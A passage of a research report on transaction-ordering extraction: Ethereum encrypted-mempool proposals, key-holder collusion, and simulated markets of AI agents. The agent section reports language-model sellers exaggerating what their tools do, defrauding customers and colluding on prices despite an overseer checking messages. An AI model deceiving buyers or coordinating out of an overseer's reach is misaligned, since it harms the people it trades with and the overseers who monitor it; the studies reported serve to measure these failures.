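The validators that Shutter relies on are also due to disappear. The Defiant's *Gnosis Chain to Abandon Its Validator Set and Settle to Ethereum* reports that the chain's governing organization has voted to turn it into a rollup, because fees cover only a small part of the cost of security. At first, Gnosis Ltd will run the single system that orders transactions. Unless the new chain also encrypts transactions, users will have to trust the company not to exploit them, much as users of Base and Arbitrum trust those networks' operators.

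### Whether extraction fell

Nobody appears to have published an independent before-and-after study of extraction on Gnosis Chain. Heimbach and colleagues examined six blockchains, but Gnosis Chain was not one of them. Shutter's developers also lacked good figures. In April 2026, brainbot was building a simulator to estimate how much money users lose to front-running.

Much of the data for such a study should be public. The sequencing contract records which transactions were encrypted, and the blockchain shows the price each trade received. Researchers would also need archives of the public mempool to identify which other orders attackers could have seen. They could then calculate the loss on each trade and compare encrypted trades with public ones of similar size and slippage limit in the same pool. They would also have to count the drawbacks of waiting against Shutter.

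Users who choose encryption may be more careful than others, so even a closely matched comparison could be misleading. A wallet could solve this by sending a random half of its users' trades through Shutter and the rest through the public mempool. Researchers would also have to track losses across the whole chain to find out whether attackers had moved to unprotected users.

With so few encrypted transactions, even a well-designed study might fail to detect an effect. Suppose attackers sandwich one in 1,000 unprotected trades, and 1,000 of Shutter's 4,000 transactions were trades. Even if encryption gave no protection, there would be a 37 percent chance of finding no attacks on those 1,000 trades. An effect on the whole chain would be even harder to detect. If one transaction in 1,000 was encrypted and the encrypted transactions were typical, perfect protection would have reduced total losses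 by only 0.1 percent.

Keypers and validators could also expect to gain very little by cheating, because the system handled only 17 transactions a day, some of which may have been the developers' own tests. Even a record without any attacks would therefore be weak evidence of how they would behave if large trades depended on them.

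## The proposals to encrypt Ethereum's mempool

Shutter relied on volunteer validators, who could decrypt transactions before fixing their order. Three proposals would add encryption to Ethereum's rules and require builders to commit to an order before anyone releases a key. EIP-8105 accepts any method of encryption, LUCID lets senders hold their own keys, and a hybrid design lets both the sender and a committee decrypt.

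### How the three designs work

In each design a transaction has a readable part, which pays the fee, and an encrypted part, which contains the trade.

*EIP-8105* (Luhn, 2025) proposes a public registry of key providers. Anyone can join by supplying a program that checks keys and decrypts with them, whether the keys come from a threshold committee, trusted hardware or something else. The builder puts encrypted transactions at the end of its block. After the builder publishes the block's contents, providers release their keys, and the committee that checks deliveries under ePBS records which keys arrived. The decrypted transactions execute at the start of the next block, in the same order.

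*EIP-8184* (Elowsson, Florentine and Ma, 2026) describes LUCID, in which the sender of an encrypted transaction keeps the key or relies on a publisher of their choice. A builder's bid for a block lists the encrypted transactions the builder has accepted, ranked by an extra "top-of-block fee" that senders offer for an early place. Once validators have voted for the block that contains the bid, the sender or publisher releases the key. The transaction executes at the start of the next block, where decrypted transactions can use up to an eighth of the space. The sender gets back 127/128 of the top-of-block fee if the key arrives in time and loses all of it otherwise.

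In the hybrid design by Benedikt and Julian, the sender encrypts the transaction with a one-time key. The block contains the encrypted transaction and a fingerprint of the key. The sender also encrypts the key so that a threshold committee can decrypt it, and has the encrypted key published in a blob. Validators check that the blob is available, and then the committee or the sender releases the key. Builders can mix encrypted and readable transactions in any order, and each transaction executes in its original place in the block. The drawback is that nobody can be certain of a block's outcome until the next block, which has to contain all the keys released in time.

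| | EIP-8105 | LUCID | Hybrid design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt | A registered provider | The sender or a chosen publisher | A committee or the sender |
| When the builder fixes the order | When it bids | When it bids | When it publishes the block |
| When the key comes out | After the builder publishes the contents | After validators vote for the block | After validators check the blob |
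| If no key comes out | The trade lapses and the sender still pays for it | The same, and the sender loses the top-of-block fee | The trade lapses and the sender still pays for it |

### Standing with Ethereum's developers

None of the three has a launch date. Each Ethereum upgrade has headliners, the main features that developers build it around. The team behind EIP-8105 sought that status in Hegotá, the upgrade due after Glamsterdam. In the forum thread *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*, the team explained that it had withdrawn and now backed LUCID. Developers rejected LUCID as a headliner in March 2026, according to EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Consensus (ACDE) Call #232*.

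*h is for hardness*, a note by developers who opposed the choice, objected that LUCID was too new, that few blockchains ran encrypted mempools at scale, and that the design leaked metadata. The developers wanted 6 to 12 months of discussion and prototypes before reconsidering LUCID for a later upgrade. In October, the rival blockchain Aptos launched an optional encrypted mempool on its main network (Brooks, 2026, *Aptos launches encrypted mempool to curb MEV on mainnet*).

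An Ethereum working group kept meeting through the spring and summer but found no convincing alternative, according to a post in LUCID's discussion thread, *EIP-8184*. The main obstacle was the need for encryption that quantum computers can't break.

LUCID's prospects have since become less clear. It formally requires FOCIL, a rule that lets a committee of validators force builders to include certain transactions. In September 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026) still listed FOCIL as a settled part of Hegotá. On 4 December, Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an AI-written news report, said that developers had removed it to focus on quantum safety. However, Elowsson and colleagues allow for a first version of LUCID without FOCIL.

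The hybrid design is still a research proposal. Its authors themselves wonder whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

### Batched threshold encryption

Shutter uses a separate key for each transaction, so a committee of n members has to publish n × B shares to decrypt B transactions. For 512 members and 200 transactions, that is 102,400 shares, or about 4.9 megabytes at 48 bytes each. *Minimal Extractable Value* points out that this data can be far larger than the block itself.

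Batched threshold encryption removes most of this traffic. In the best schemes, each member publishes one short message per block, and together these messages decrypt all the transactions in the block and leave the others encrypted. The 512 members would publish about 25 kilobytes in total, however many transactions the block contained. *Beyond censorship resistance* (Abraham, Garimidi and Neu, 2026) calls batched threshold encryption the leading approach for general encrypted mempools.

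*SoK: Encrypted Mempools Through the MEV Lens* (Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes three further advances. With "silent setup", members create their keys independently, whereas Shutter's keypers must deal shares to one another. "Epochless" schemes let users encrypt a transaction without tying it to a particular batch, so if it misses one block it can go into the next. Collision-free encoding prevents two transactions from claiming the same slot in a batch. In earlier schemes, an attacker could use such a collision to keep a victim's transaction out.

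No scheme yet has everything Ethereum needs. Elowsson and colleagues require silent setup with small public keys, decryption without rounds of messages between members, no trusted party at the start, compact encrypted messages, and a credible path to quantum safety. The scheme must also withstand attackers who submit altered messages and study how the committee decrypts them. Benedikt and Julian show where the main candidates fall short:

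| Candidate | Shortcoming |
|---|---|
| Classical schemes and several designed for mempools | Members have to create the key jointly, and repeat the process when the committee changes |
| A silent-setup scheme by Garg and co-authors | Each member's public key grows with the size of the committee |
| A more recent silent-setup scheme with small keys | Encrypted messages are fairly large, and protection against altered messages is weaker |

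EIP-8105 and LUCID avoid the problem by leaving the choice of encryption to users and key holders. Ethereum could then launch them before the cryptography is ready, but nobody would have to use a committee.

One contributor to the LUCID thread argues that Ethereum needn't wait for a better scheme. The sender would split the key into shares and encrypt each one to a different committee member, using ordinary quantum-safe encryption. The network would accept the key only after enough members had released their shares, even if the sender published it. Every transaction would need one encrypted share per member. At about 1.1 kilobytes per share, a typical size for such encryption, the space LUCID reserves for this data would hold shares for fewer than 60 members. The contributor suggests storing the shares elsewhere if the committee is larger.

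### What metadata gives away

Encrypting a trade doesn't hide the data around it, which Garimidi and colleagues list as the message's size, the time it appeared, the network address it came from, the account paying for it and the fee offered. Regular purchases are easy to guess, as the attacks on Base showed. The amount of computation a sender pays for can also suggest which exchange the trade will use.

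Users can pad their messages, delay them or send them through an anonymity network such as Tor, though each method uses more bandwidth or takes more time. Fees are harder to hide, because builders who couldn't see them would fill blocks with transactions whose senders can't pay. A cryptographic proof that the sender has enough money could solve this but would add a lot of computation.

LUCID lets one account pay the fee while a different, hidden account makes the trade. In *A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* (2026), Herold argues that this makes LUCID hard to use correctly. The paying account mustn't be traceable to the user, so the user has to fund it through a privacy service or get a third party to pay, who could then reveal whose transaction it was. Aptos's encrypted mempool leaves the sender's address and fee visible, and its minimum gas price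 is twice the usual one, according to Radar Digital's *Aptos activates Encrypted Mempool on mainnet* (2026).

In *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (September 2026), Lin, Li and Lai calculated how much information must leak for sandwich attacks to be profitable. They assume a constant-product pool without fees, and attackers who know which tokens the victim is trading, in which direction, and the slippage tolerance τ, but know only a range for the order's size. An attacker's first purchase must leave the victim's trade valid at every size in that range.

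Under these assumptions, only the bottom of the range, ℓ, matters. A given first purchase worsens the price proportionally more for a small order than for a large one, so the attacker has to plan for the smallest order possible. The most profit the attacker can guarantee, before costs, is

τℓ(X + ℓ) / (X + τℓ)

where X is the pool's reserve of the token the victim pays with. When the attacker knows the exact size, this reproduces the 330 USDC from the background section's example with a 1 percent slippage limit.

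In the paper's example, the pool holds 1,000,000 units, the slippage tolerance is 2 percent and an attack costs 100 units. The attacker can guarantee a profit only after learning that the order is larger than about 4,976 units. This threshold is roughly the attack's cost divided by the slippage tolerance, so halving the tolerance roughly doubles the threshold.

An attacker who accepts occasional losses may attack whenever the expected profit is high enough, even if the mempool completely hides the size of a user's trade. Hiding the trade's direction gives stronger protection, because no single trade placed ahead of it can worsen the price for both a buyer and a seller.

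### The option not to reveal

If senders hold their own keys, they can wait to see what happens before deciding whether to reveal them. Benedikt and Julian give an example in which ETH trades at 4,500 USDC. An arbitrageur submits encrypted trades, some suited to prices of 4,490, 4,480 and so on, and others to prices above 4,500. Just before the deadline, the arbitrageur reveals only the trades that have become profitable. The rest take up space that other users could have used. This resembles the builder's free option under ePBS, except that any sender can have it.

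An attacker can use the same option to front-run a hidden trade by guesswork. The attacker places an encrypted purchase ahead of a transaction they suspect is also a purchase, waits for the victim's key, and reveals their own key only if the guess was right. By placing k transactions ahead of the victim, the attacker can prepare for many possibilities, because there are 2ᵏ combinations of revealing and withholding.

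LUCID makes this expensive by keeping the top-of-block fee of anyone who doesn't reveal. If revealing turns out to be worthwhile with probability p and then earns V, the highest fee the attacker can afford is

pV / ((1 − p) + p/128)

Suppose the sandwich would earn 330 USDC. An attacker with a 25 percent chance of guessing right can afford a fee of about 110 USDC. The victim can outbid that at a final cost of less than 1 USDC, because LUCID refunds the rest after the reveal. But if the attacker is 90 percent sure, the victim has to put up about 2,775 USDC and finally pays about 22. (This counts only the fee for the attacker's first trade.)

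Herold mainly doubts whether users could choose such a fee sensibly, since they don't know how much an attacker has guessed. LUCID also lets users limit how many encrypted transactions may execute before theirs, but this limit becomes harder to satisfy as more people use the system, especially if arbitrageurs compete for the first places.

In response to the worry about spam, Elowsson and colleagues argue that ordinary transactions can fill the space that withheld ones leave in the next block. They also describe a variant that executes decrypted trades in a second part of the same block. A shorter time between the commitment and the reveal generally makes the option less valuable, because prices have less time to move. Herold also sees some benefit in the arbitrage, because it brings newer prices onto the blockchain and the lost fees remove part of the profit.

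Builders could gain an option as well. A committee votes on which keys arrived in time, and the next builder must follow the result if it is clear. But if 45 percent vote yes, 45 percent vote no and the other 10 percent send contradictory votes, the builder can choose whether to execute the trade. LUCID doesn't punish contradictory votes, so an arbitrageur could pay committee members to send them.

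Under EIP-8105, the key providers hold the option. A commenter in *Universal Enshrined Encrypted Mempool EIP* objects that a provider could hold back a swap's key until it knew whether the swap was profitable. Luhn leaves penalties to arrangements outside the protocol. To limit the danger to other users, each provider lists the providers it trusts, and builders can't place its transactions behind those of a provider not on the list.

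The hybrid design comes closest to removing the sender's option, because the committee decrypts whether or not the sender cooperates. The option returns if the committee is offline. Changing the committee often would make such outages hard to predict, but a user whose transaction was not included before the change would have to encrypt and send it again.

### Collusion among key holders

Relying on a committee brings back the risk of undetected collusion. A common answer is to make members deposit money that they lose if they collude. In a second result from September 2026, *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues calculate how large that penalty has to be.

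In one model, a group of committee members that sells its ability to decrypt pays a one-time penalty and has to leave the committee. The penalty deters the group if it is at least as large as the value of everything the buyer can read afterwards, with future periods discounted. In the model's example, one period's trades are worth $50,000 to the buyer, and each later period counts for 5 percent less than the one before.

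| Lifetime of the key | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| One period | $50,000 |
| Four periods | about $185,500 |
| Permanent | $1,000,000 |

With a permanent key, a single leak is worth $1 million (50,000 / (1 − 0.95)). Shutter is somewhere in between because its keypers derive each key from a longer-lived secret, so a leak of their shares would expose every period until they generated a new secret.

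The calculation assumes that a leak becomes public, which Garimidi and colleagues doubt. If members could keep selling access after paying a single penalty, they would profit from every later period, and changing keys often wouldn't reduce the penalty needed. Even if the leak came to light, the penalty would have to be 2.5 times as large if investigators could identify the sellers only 40 percent of the time.

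*An Anti-Collusion Mechanism for Threshold Encrypted Mempools* explores a design meant to stay secure even if the whole committee colludes. LUCID users can avoid committees by keeping their own keys, but they can then choose not to reveal them. Until better cryptography arrives, designers have to accept some risk of either committee collusion or senders not revealing their keys.

### Users who sell their keys

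Even perfect encryption protects only users who keep their keys secret. Garimidi and colleagues expect searchers to offer to pay users for their keys, and most users don't know what their information is worth. With a 1 percent slippage limit, the buyer in the running example could lose about 270 USDC to a sandwich attack. A searcher who paid 100 USDC for the key could still make a profit, and the buyer would lose 170 USDC overall while believing they had earned 100. Stockbrokers such as Robinhood already offer free trading and sell their customers' order flow.

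Builders could also pressure users to send readable transactions by giving those transactions better places in the block. LUCID counters this by reserving room for encrypted trades at the start of the next block. Elowsson and colleagues also argue that private channels would have to offer better terms to keep users who had an encrypted alternative.

That helps only if somebody compares the terms. Herold expects wallets to make most of these choices and warns that they might send users to a key publisher that pays the wallet. Today's private channels create the same conflict of interest.

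### Back-running refunds

Passerat-Palmbach objects that all current proposals would block order-flow auctions, and the refunds they pay, along with harmful attacks. He works at Flashbots, which runs such an auction, but users could still lose money. The buyer in the running example could lose a refund of 2,209 USDC. One participant in a working-group call in March said that users now typically get back about 90 percent of the proceeds from back-running, according to the call summary *Encrypt The Mempool #2* (2026).

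LUCID's designers reply that users can include their own back-run, because the sender or key publisher can bundle a second encrypted transaction directly behind the first. Nobody can test that second trade against the final state of the market beforehand, so it has to check prices on the blockchain as it executes. To recover the 2,727 USDC of arbitrage profit in the example, it would have to buy 9.09 ETH at a lower price elsewhere and sell it into the pool. It would use more computation than an ordinary back-run and might get a worse price. Nobody has yet measured how much of today's refunds this approach would preserve.

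Another suggestion from the call was to let users share some details with searchers while preventing front-running. That would restore competition for back-runs but also bring back the leaks that order-flow auctions have today.

### What encryption can and cannot remove

Whether encryption can stop a kind of extraction depends on whether the extractor needs to read someone's trade before it executes.

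| Extraction | What the extractor needs to know | Effect of hiding trades |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attack | A pending trade | Prevents it, apart from guesses |
| Copying a profitable trade | A pending trade | Prevents it, apart from guesses |
| Back-running | The pool's price after a trade | Delays it, unless someone prepared a trade in advance |
| Liquidation | The state of a loan | Can delay it if a hidden trade triggers it |
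| CEX-DEX arbitrage | Public prices | Leaves it in place |

Lin, Li and Lai prove that arbitrage can remain possible even when pending trades are perfectly hidden. If the rest of the market still trades at the pool's original price, an arbitrageur can earn up to q²/(X + q) after a trade of size q. For the 30,000 USDC purchase, the maximum is again 2,727 USDC.

Delay in revealing transactions can itself create opportunities for manipulation. Rondelet and Kilbourn (2023), in *Mempool Privacy*, argued that researchers should judge hidden mempools by their market effects as well as their cryptography. Marsh (2026), in *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay*, applies this to perpetual futures, which are contracts with no end date whose holders make regular payments to one another based on the contract's price. An attacker due to receive a payment can increase it by submitting a hidden trade that distorts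 the price. Arbitrageurs can't respond until the next block because the current block's order is already fixed.

Suppose the distortion lasts 12 seconds on average without encryption, and encryption delays the response by one 12-second slot. In Marsh's model, the average distortion over a two-minute measurement period roughly doubles. Encryption could still help overall if it made the attacker's trade less accurate, but attackers always know their own trades. Marsh proposes that, after the reveal, exchanges leave time for arbitrage before measuring the price and calculating payments.

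Encrypting the mempool can't prevent liquidity providers' largest loss, which is to CEX-DEX arbitrageurs. These arbitrageurs earned about $12 million a month between August 2023 and March 2025, mostly at the providers' expense. Sandwich attacks in the public mempool, which encryption can prevent, cost traders about $1.4 million over 30 days around March 2026. The periods differ, but the loss to arbitrage is probably several times as large.

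Private channels already protect most trades from sandwich attacks, so a large part of encryption's benefit would be that users no longer have to trust builders. Encryption could also weaken large builders, because if users sent valuable trades to the public mempool in encrypted form, a new builder could include them on the same terms as Titan. But Elowsson and colleagues expect most CEX-DEX arbitrage to remain in ordinary, unencrypted transactions, which arbitrageurs could keep sending privately to the builders they prefer.

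## Experiments with AI agents as buyers, sellers and traders

An AI agent in a market is a program, usually built on a language model, that searches for goods, negotiates and pays on someone's behalf. Researchers have tested such agents almost entirely in simulated markets. Most of the losses they found come from poor choices, misleading sellers and weak bargaining, not from extraction in the sense used so far. But several experiments show that agents' choices depend on the order in which offers reach them, so control over that order is valuable.

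### Standards for tools, payment and identity

Aldridge describes three open standards that support agent commerce:

- The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, lets an agent find and use outside tools such as databases. Without a standard, connecting 100 agents to 100 tools could take 10,000 separate connections. With one, developers adapt each agent and each tool once, 200 jobs in all.
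- x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets an agent pay for data or an online service. The seller's server answers a request with its payment terms. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, such as USDC, and repeats the request. An intermediary settles the payment on a blockchain, and the server then delivers.
- ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard from August 2025, gives each agent an identity on the blockchain, along with public records of customers' feedback and independent checks of its work.

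None of these determines who gets a scarce good when several agents want it. Aldridge, who has designed a matching method to do this, considers allocation the missing layer.

Agents that pay on a blockchain are also subject to its ordering rules. If two agents try to buy the last ticket from a program on Ethereum, the one whose transaction comes first in the block gets it, and the builder chooses the order. A payment of a fixed amount of USDC can't be sandwiched, because there is no price for an attacker to worsen. But an agent that holds ETH has to swap it for USDC first, and that swap is as exposed to sandwiching as any other user's.

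### The advantage of answering first

At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which agents represented both customers and businesses. Customers wanted particular restaurant dishes or home services, plus extras such as parking. Their agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

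An order was worth twice the average price of its items if it met all of the customer's requirements, and nothing otherwise. A customer who paid $18 for a meal with an average price of $20 would gain $22, but would lose the $18 if they required parking and the restaurant had none.

When the agents received a list of the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Lengthening their list of results from three to 100 worsened their choices and reduced customers' total gains by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

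Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first offer in 60 to 100 percent of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. The advantage was smallest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, accepting the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent. A business facing such customers could gain more by replying faster than by improving its offer, much as trading firms gain by reaching a stale quote before their rivals.

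These rates don't measure how much customers lost. In a companion test of search rankings, the three competing businesses were identical. If the three offers were identical too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first one. Taking the first offer is more likely to be harmful when an agent contacts many unsuitable businesses, because a bad offer may arrive first. Bansal and colleagues suggest this as one reason why longer lists led to worse choices.

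All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have rerun the test directly on 2026 models. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for booking agents, treats the bias as something a model must overcome before researchers can measure its preferences. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes a related effect in simulated trading, where the first offer in a session influenced later offers, even those from the other side of the market. One small model partly reversed this pattern.

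### What a place on the page is worth

Shopping agents also respond to where a product appears. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested three models in a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they created 500 versions of the page with random positions, prices, ratings and badges. Because the positions were random, differences in selection rates between them show the effect of position itself.

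The table applies their estimates to eight identical products. Without any bias, each position would get 12.5 percent of the choices. The last column shows how much a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top row could raise its price without losing sales.

| Model | Favourite position | Share of choices there | Value of the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | +91% |
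| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | +113% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | +17% |

Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain text list instead of a page. It could also change without warning. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top.

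The platform also controls badges and labels. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9 percent. A platform that ranks products for AI shoppers therefore has some of the power of a block builder. However, the platform influences which seller gets the sale, while a builder can change the price a trader pays.

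The price equivalents in the table are probably too high, because doubling the price likely goes well beyond the changes Allouah and colleagues tested. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such effects more directly. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence of praise or a similar cue to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time.

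At equal prices, six of these cues each won at least 95 percent of the choices, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent, far below the 65 to 138 percent that Allouah and colleagues estimated for the "Overall Pick" badge. The gap may exist because a platform's endorsement carries more weight than a seller's own claims, but the two experiments also used different products and models. Buecheler and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4o and other older models.

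### Sellers that write for AI buyers

Sellers can exploit these habits by rewriting their listings. In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent. The product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the shopping model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few raised the share by more than 20 points.

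Only one seller adapted in that experiment. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let every seller adapt and used models released in 2026. The market was simulated, but the products were real data tools, ten for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data. Tang and colleagues ran every tool beforehand, so they knew which of 360 questions each could answer.

Each seller agent knew what its tool returned, and its only objective was to get the tool chosen more often. It could rewrite the tool's description before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw only the descriptions, in random order. The table shows the results for the Amazon tools.

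| | Original descriptions | Rewritten by four of the models | Rewritten by Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of data each tool claims but mostly fails to return | 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Questions answered | 87–89% | At most 7 points lower | 29–31% |
| Choices going to the best tool | 63% | 21–70% | 11% |

A buyer choosing tools at random would have answered 28 percent of the questions. When the sellers were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they exaggerated only mildly. Buyers often switched away from the best tool, but mostly to others that also worked. The Gemini sellers copied each other until their descriptions were nearly the same. Buyers then chose tools that answered almost nothing between 867 and 1,926 times out of 7,200 in each market, although no buyer had chosen those tools under the original descriptions.

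The experiment also provides the best evidence on whether 2026 models still favour the first option listed. Buyers picked the first tool 8 to 25 percent of the time when descriptions differed and 61 to 79 percent of the time once descriptions had converged, compared with 10 percent by chance. They largely ignored the order when they had better information, so control of the list was worth most when sellers had made their offers indistinguishable.

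Adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions, telling them to claim only what their tools return, made the Gemini sellers exaggerate only mildly. But the vendor writes those instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out.

Agents are also easy to cheat when the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs, as a car mechanic does. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1 on both sides. Over repeated dealings, sellers got away with widespread fraud because the customers' agents seemed to judge them mostly by price.

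### Bargaining between unequal agents

When two agents haggle over a price, one side's gain is the other's loss. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain in simulated sales of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price. The buyer also knew its own budget, and the seller also knew the estimated wholesale cost.

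In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 bargained against itself. Weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than this baseline when they replaced the buyer, and received 7 to 14 percent less when they replaced the seller. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate these figures. In the worst case, a seller's profit would fall by more than 14 percent, because the wholesale cost stays the same when the price drops.

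Some buyers paid more than the retail price when their budget was 20 percent above it. Often the seller had asked about the budget early on, and the buyer had revealed it despite being told not to unless necessary. The seller then raised its offers towards that figure. A seller can learn the worst price a buyer will accept from the buyer's budget, just as a sandwich attacker can learn it from a slippage limit. The stronger models in the study, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, avoided this mistake.

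The weakest models sometimes failed to stay within their limits. As a buyer, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in nearly 12 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for GPT-4.1.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to a real market. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade personal belongings on their behalf, with a budget of $100 per person. The agents negotiated without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

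All the agents in that run used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. To compare models, Anthropic ran the market three more times without carrying out the deals. In two of those runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so these gaps are 12 or 13 percent. In one run, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while in another a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

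Participants hardly noticed a difference between Opus and Haiku deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on prices.

The real run shows that agents can trade physical goods for money, but the price gaps come from runs in which no goods or money were exchanged. The participants were all volunteers from the company that sells both models.

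Paying for a better model may not always help, because how models rank depends on the market. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested models as sellers in simulated auctions. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the main version, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Claude when the customers' side was adversarial.

### Collusion among traders that learn

Agents can also harm other traders by competing less with each other. Aldridge reports that Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this in simulated financial markets with reinforcement-learning traders, programs that learn from the profits and losses of their own trades. The programs learned to react too little to what they knew, without communicating or being told to cooperate. This kept their profits above the competitive level and made prices less informative.

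A simplified example shows why trading less can be more profitable. Suppose two traders learn that a share is worth $12 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for every share.

| Shares bought by A and B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
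| 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

If both hold back, each earns $2,000 more, at the expense of the people who sold them the shares, and the price stays further from the true value. But A can earn another $2,250 by breaking ranks. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which the restraint can survive this temptation:

- Punishment threats: if B responds by buying 4,000 shares in later rounds, A loses $2,000 each time, which soon outweighs the gain. This works only when prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too large.
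- Shared learning biases: programs that learn in the same way can make the same mistakes and all trade too cautiously. This can persist even in efficient markets.

Shared biases would be hard for regulators to deal with, because there is no agreement or threat to find. They also weaken a reassuring result from 1993, when Gode and Sunder showed that simulated traders who bid at random, but never at a loss, achieve nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as people do. Aldridge points out that this result assumes traders' errors are independent. Agents built on the same model may all make the same error at once.

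Language models can also coordinate in words. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers and five buyers, all run by language models, mostly GPT-4.1. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds, allowing up to 150 trades.

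In some sessions, sellers could message one another. In others, an overseer program also checked the messages for collusion, or a note from the chief executive threatened to shut down any seller that didn't maintain healthy profit margins. The first two numerical columns are reported averages, and the last two are rough estimates derived from them.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades | Buyers' total gain |
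|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 | $980 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 | $410 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 | $800 |
| Messages and threat | $96.26 | $378 | 23 | $90 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 | 28 | $110 |

Sellers who could communicate asked for higher prices, but so many trades failed that they earned less in total. Most of the buyers' loss was therefore waste, since each missed trade destroyed $20 of possible gains. The fall in sellers' profit could be due to chance, as there were only ten sessions of each kind and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The communicating sellers did better towards the end, so collusion might have been profitable in a longer market.

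The overseer lowered the price, but had almost no effect once the sellers were under threat. The price also varied with the model, averaging $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers and $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers in a separate comparison. Both models are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents would behave.

### The lack of evidence from live markets

None of these experiments measures extraction by or against language-model agents in a live market. Project Deal's real run is the only one where agents exchanged goods for money, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

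The blockchain studies can't fill this gap because they identify traders by address, and an address doesn't show whether a person, an ordinary bot or a language model controls it. If many agents registered under ERC-8004, researchers could compare the prices those agents get with the prices other users get on similar trades. They would still have to allow for possible differences between agents that register and those that don't.

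## Which design principles could carry over to markets of AI agents

The stock-market and blockchain cases suggest five design principles for markets where AI agents trade. Nobody appears to have tested any of them as a remedy in a live agent market. For each principle, the table lists the failure it might address, the closest evidence from those cases, and the basis for applying it to agents.

| Principle | Failure among agents | Closest evidence | Basis |
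|---|---|---|---|
| Make arrival time within an interval irrelevant | Buyers' agents accept the first offer | Losses on stale quotes rose in Taiwan when batches ended | Analogy |
| Hide offers until everyone has committed | Agents reveal what their users would pay | Ethereum's private channels see far fewer sandwich attacks | Analogy |
| Separate whoever orders requests from whoever profits | A platform ranks offers and also trades | MEV-Boost helped small validators, with no sign that traders lost less | Conjecture |
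| Make competitors bid captured value back to its source | Platforms keep the gains from users' orders | CoW Swap and order-flow auctions return some of it | Analogy, plus simulated auctions without refunds |
| Make breaches of the rules visible | Platforms invent bids, and agents exceed their instructions | Shutter's public queue exposed reordering but carried no penalty | Theory, plus checks on simulated logs |

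### Twenty agents and five hotel rooms

Suppose twenty travellers send shopping agents to a booking platform that offers five identical hotel rooms, discounted to $100 each. The travellers' maximum prices range from $105 to $200 in steps of $5.

Under first-come service, the five fastest agents get the rooms. If an agent's speed is unrelated to how much its traveller values a room, the winners value their rooms at $152.50 on average and gain an average of $52.50. Travellers would therefore pay for faster agents, and that spending could use up much of the discount.

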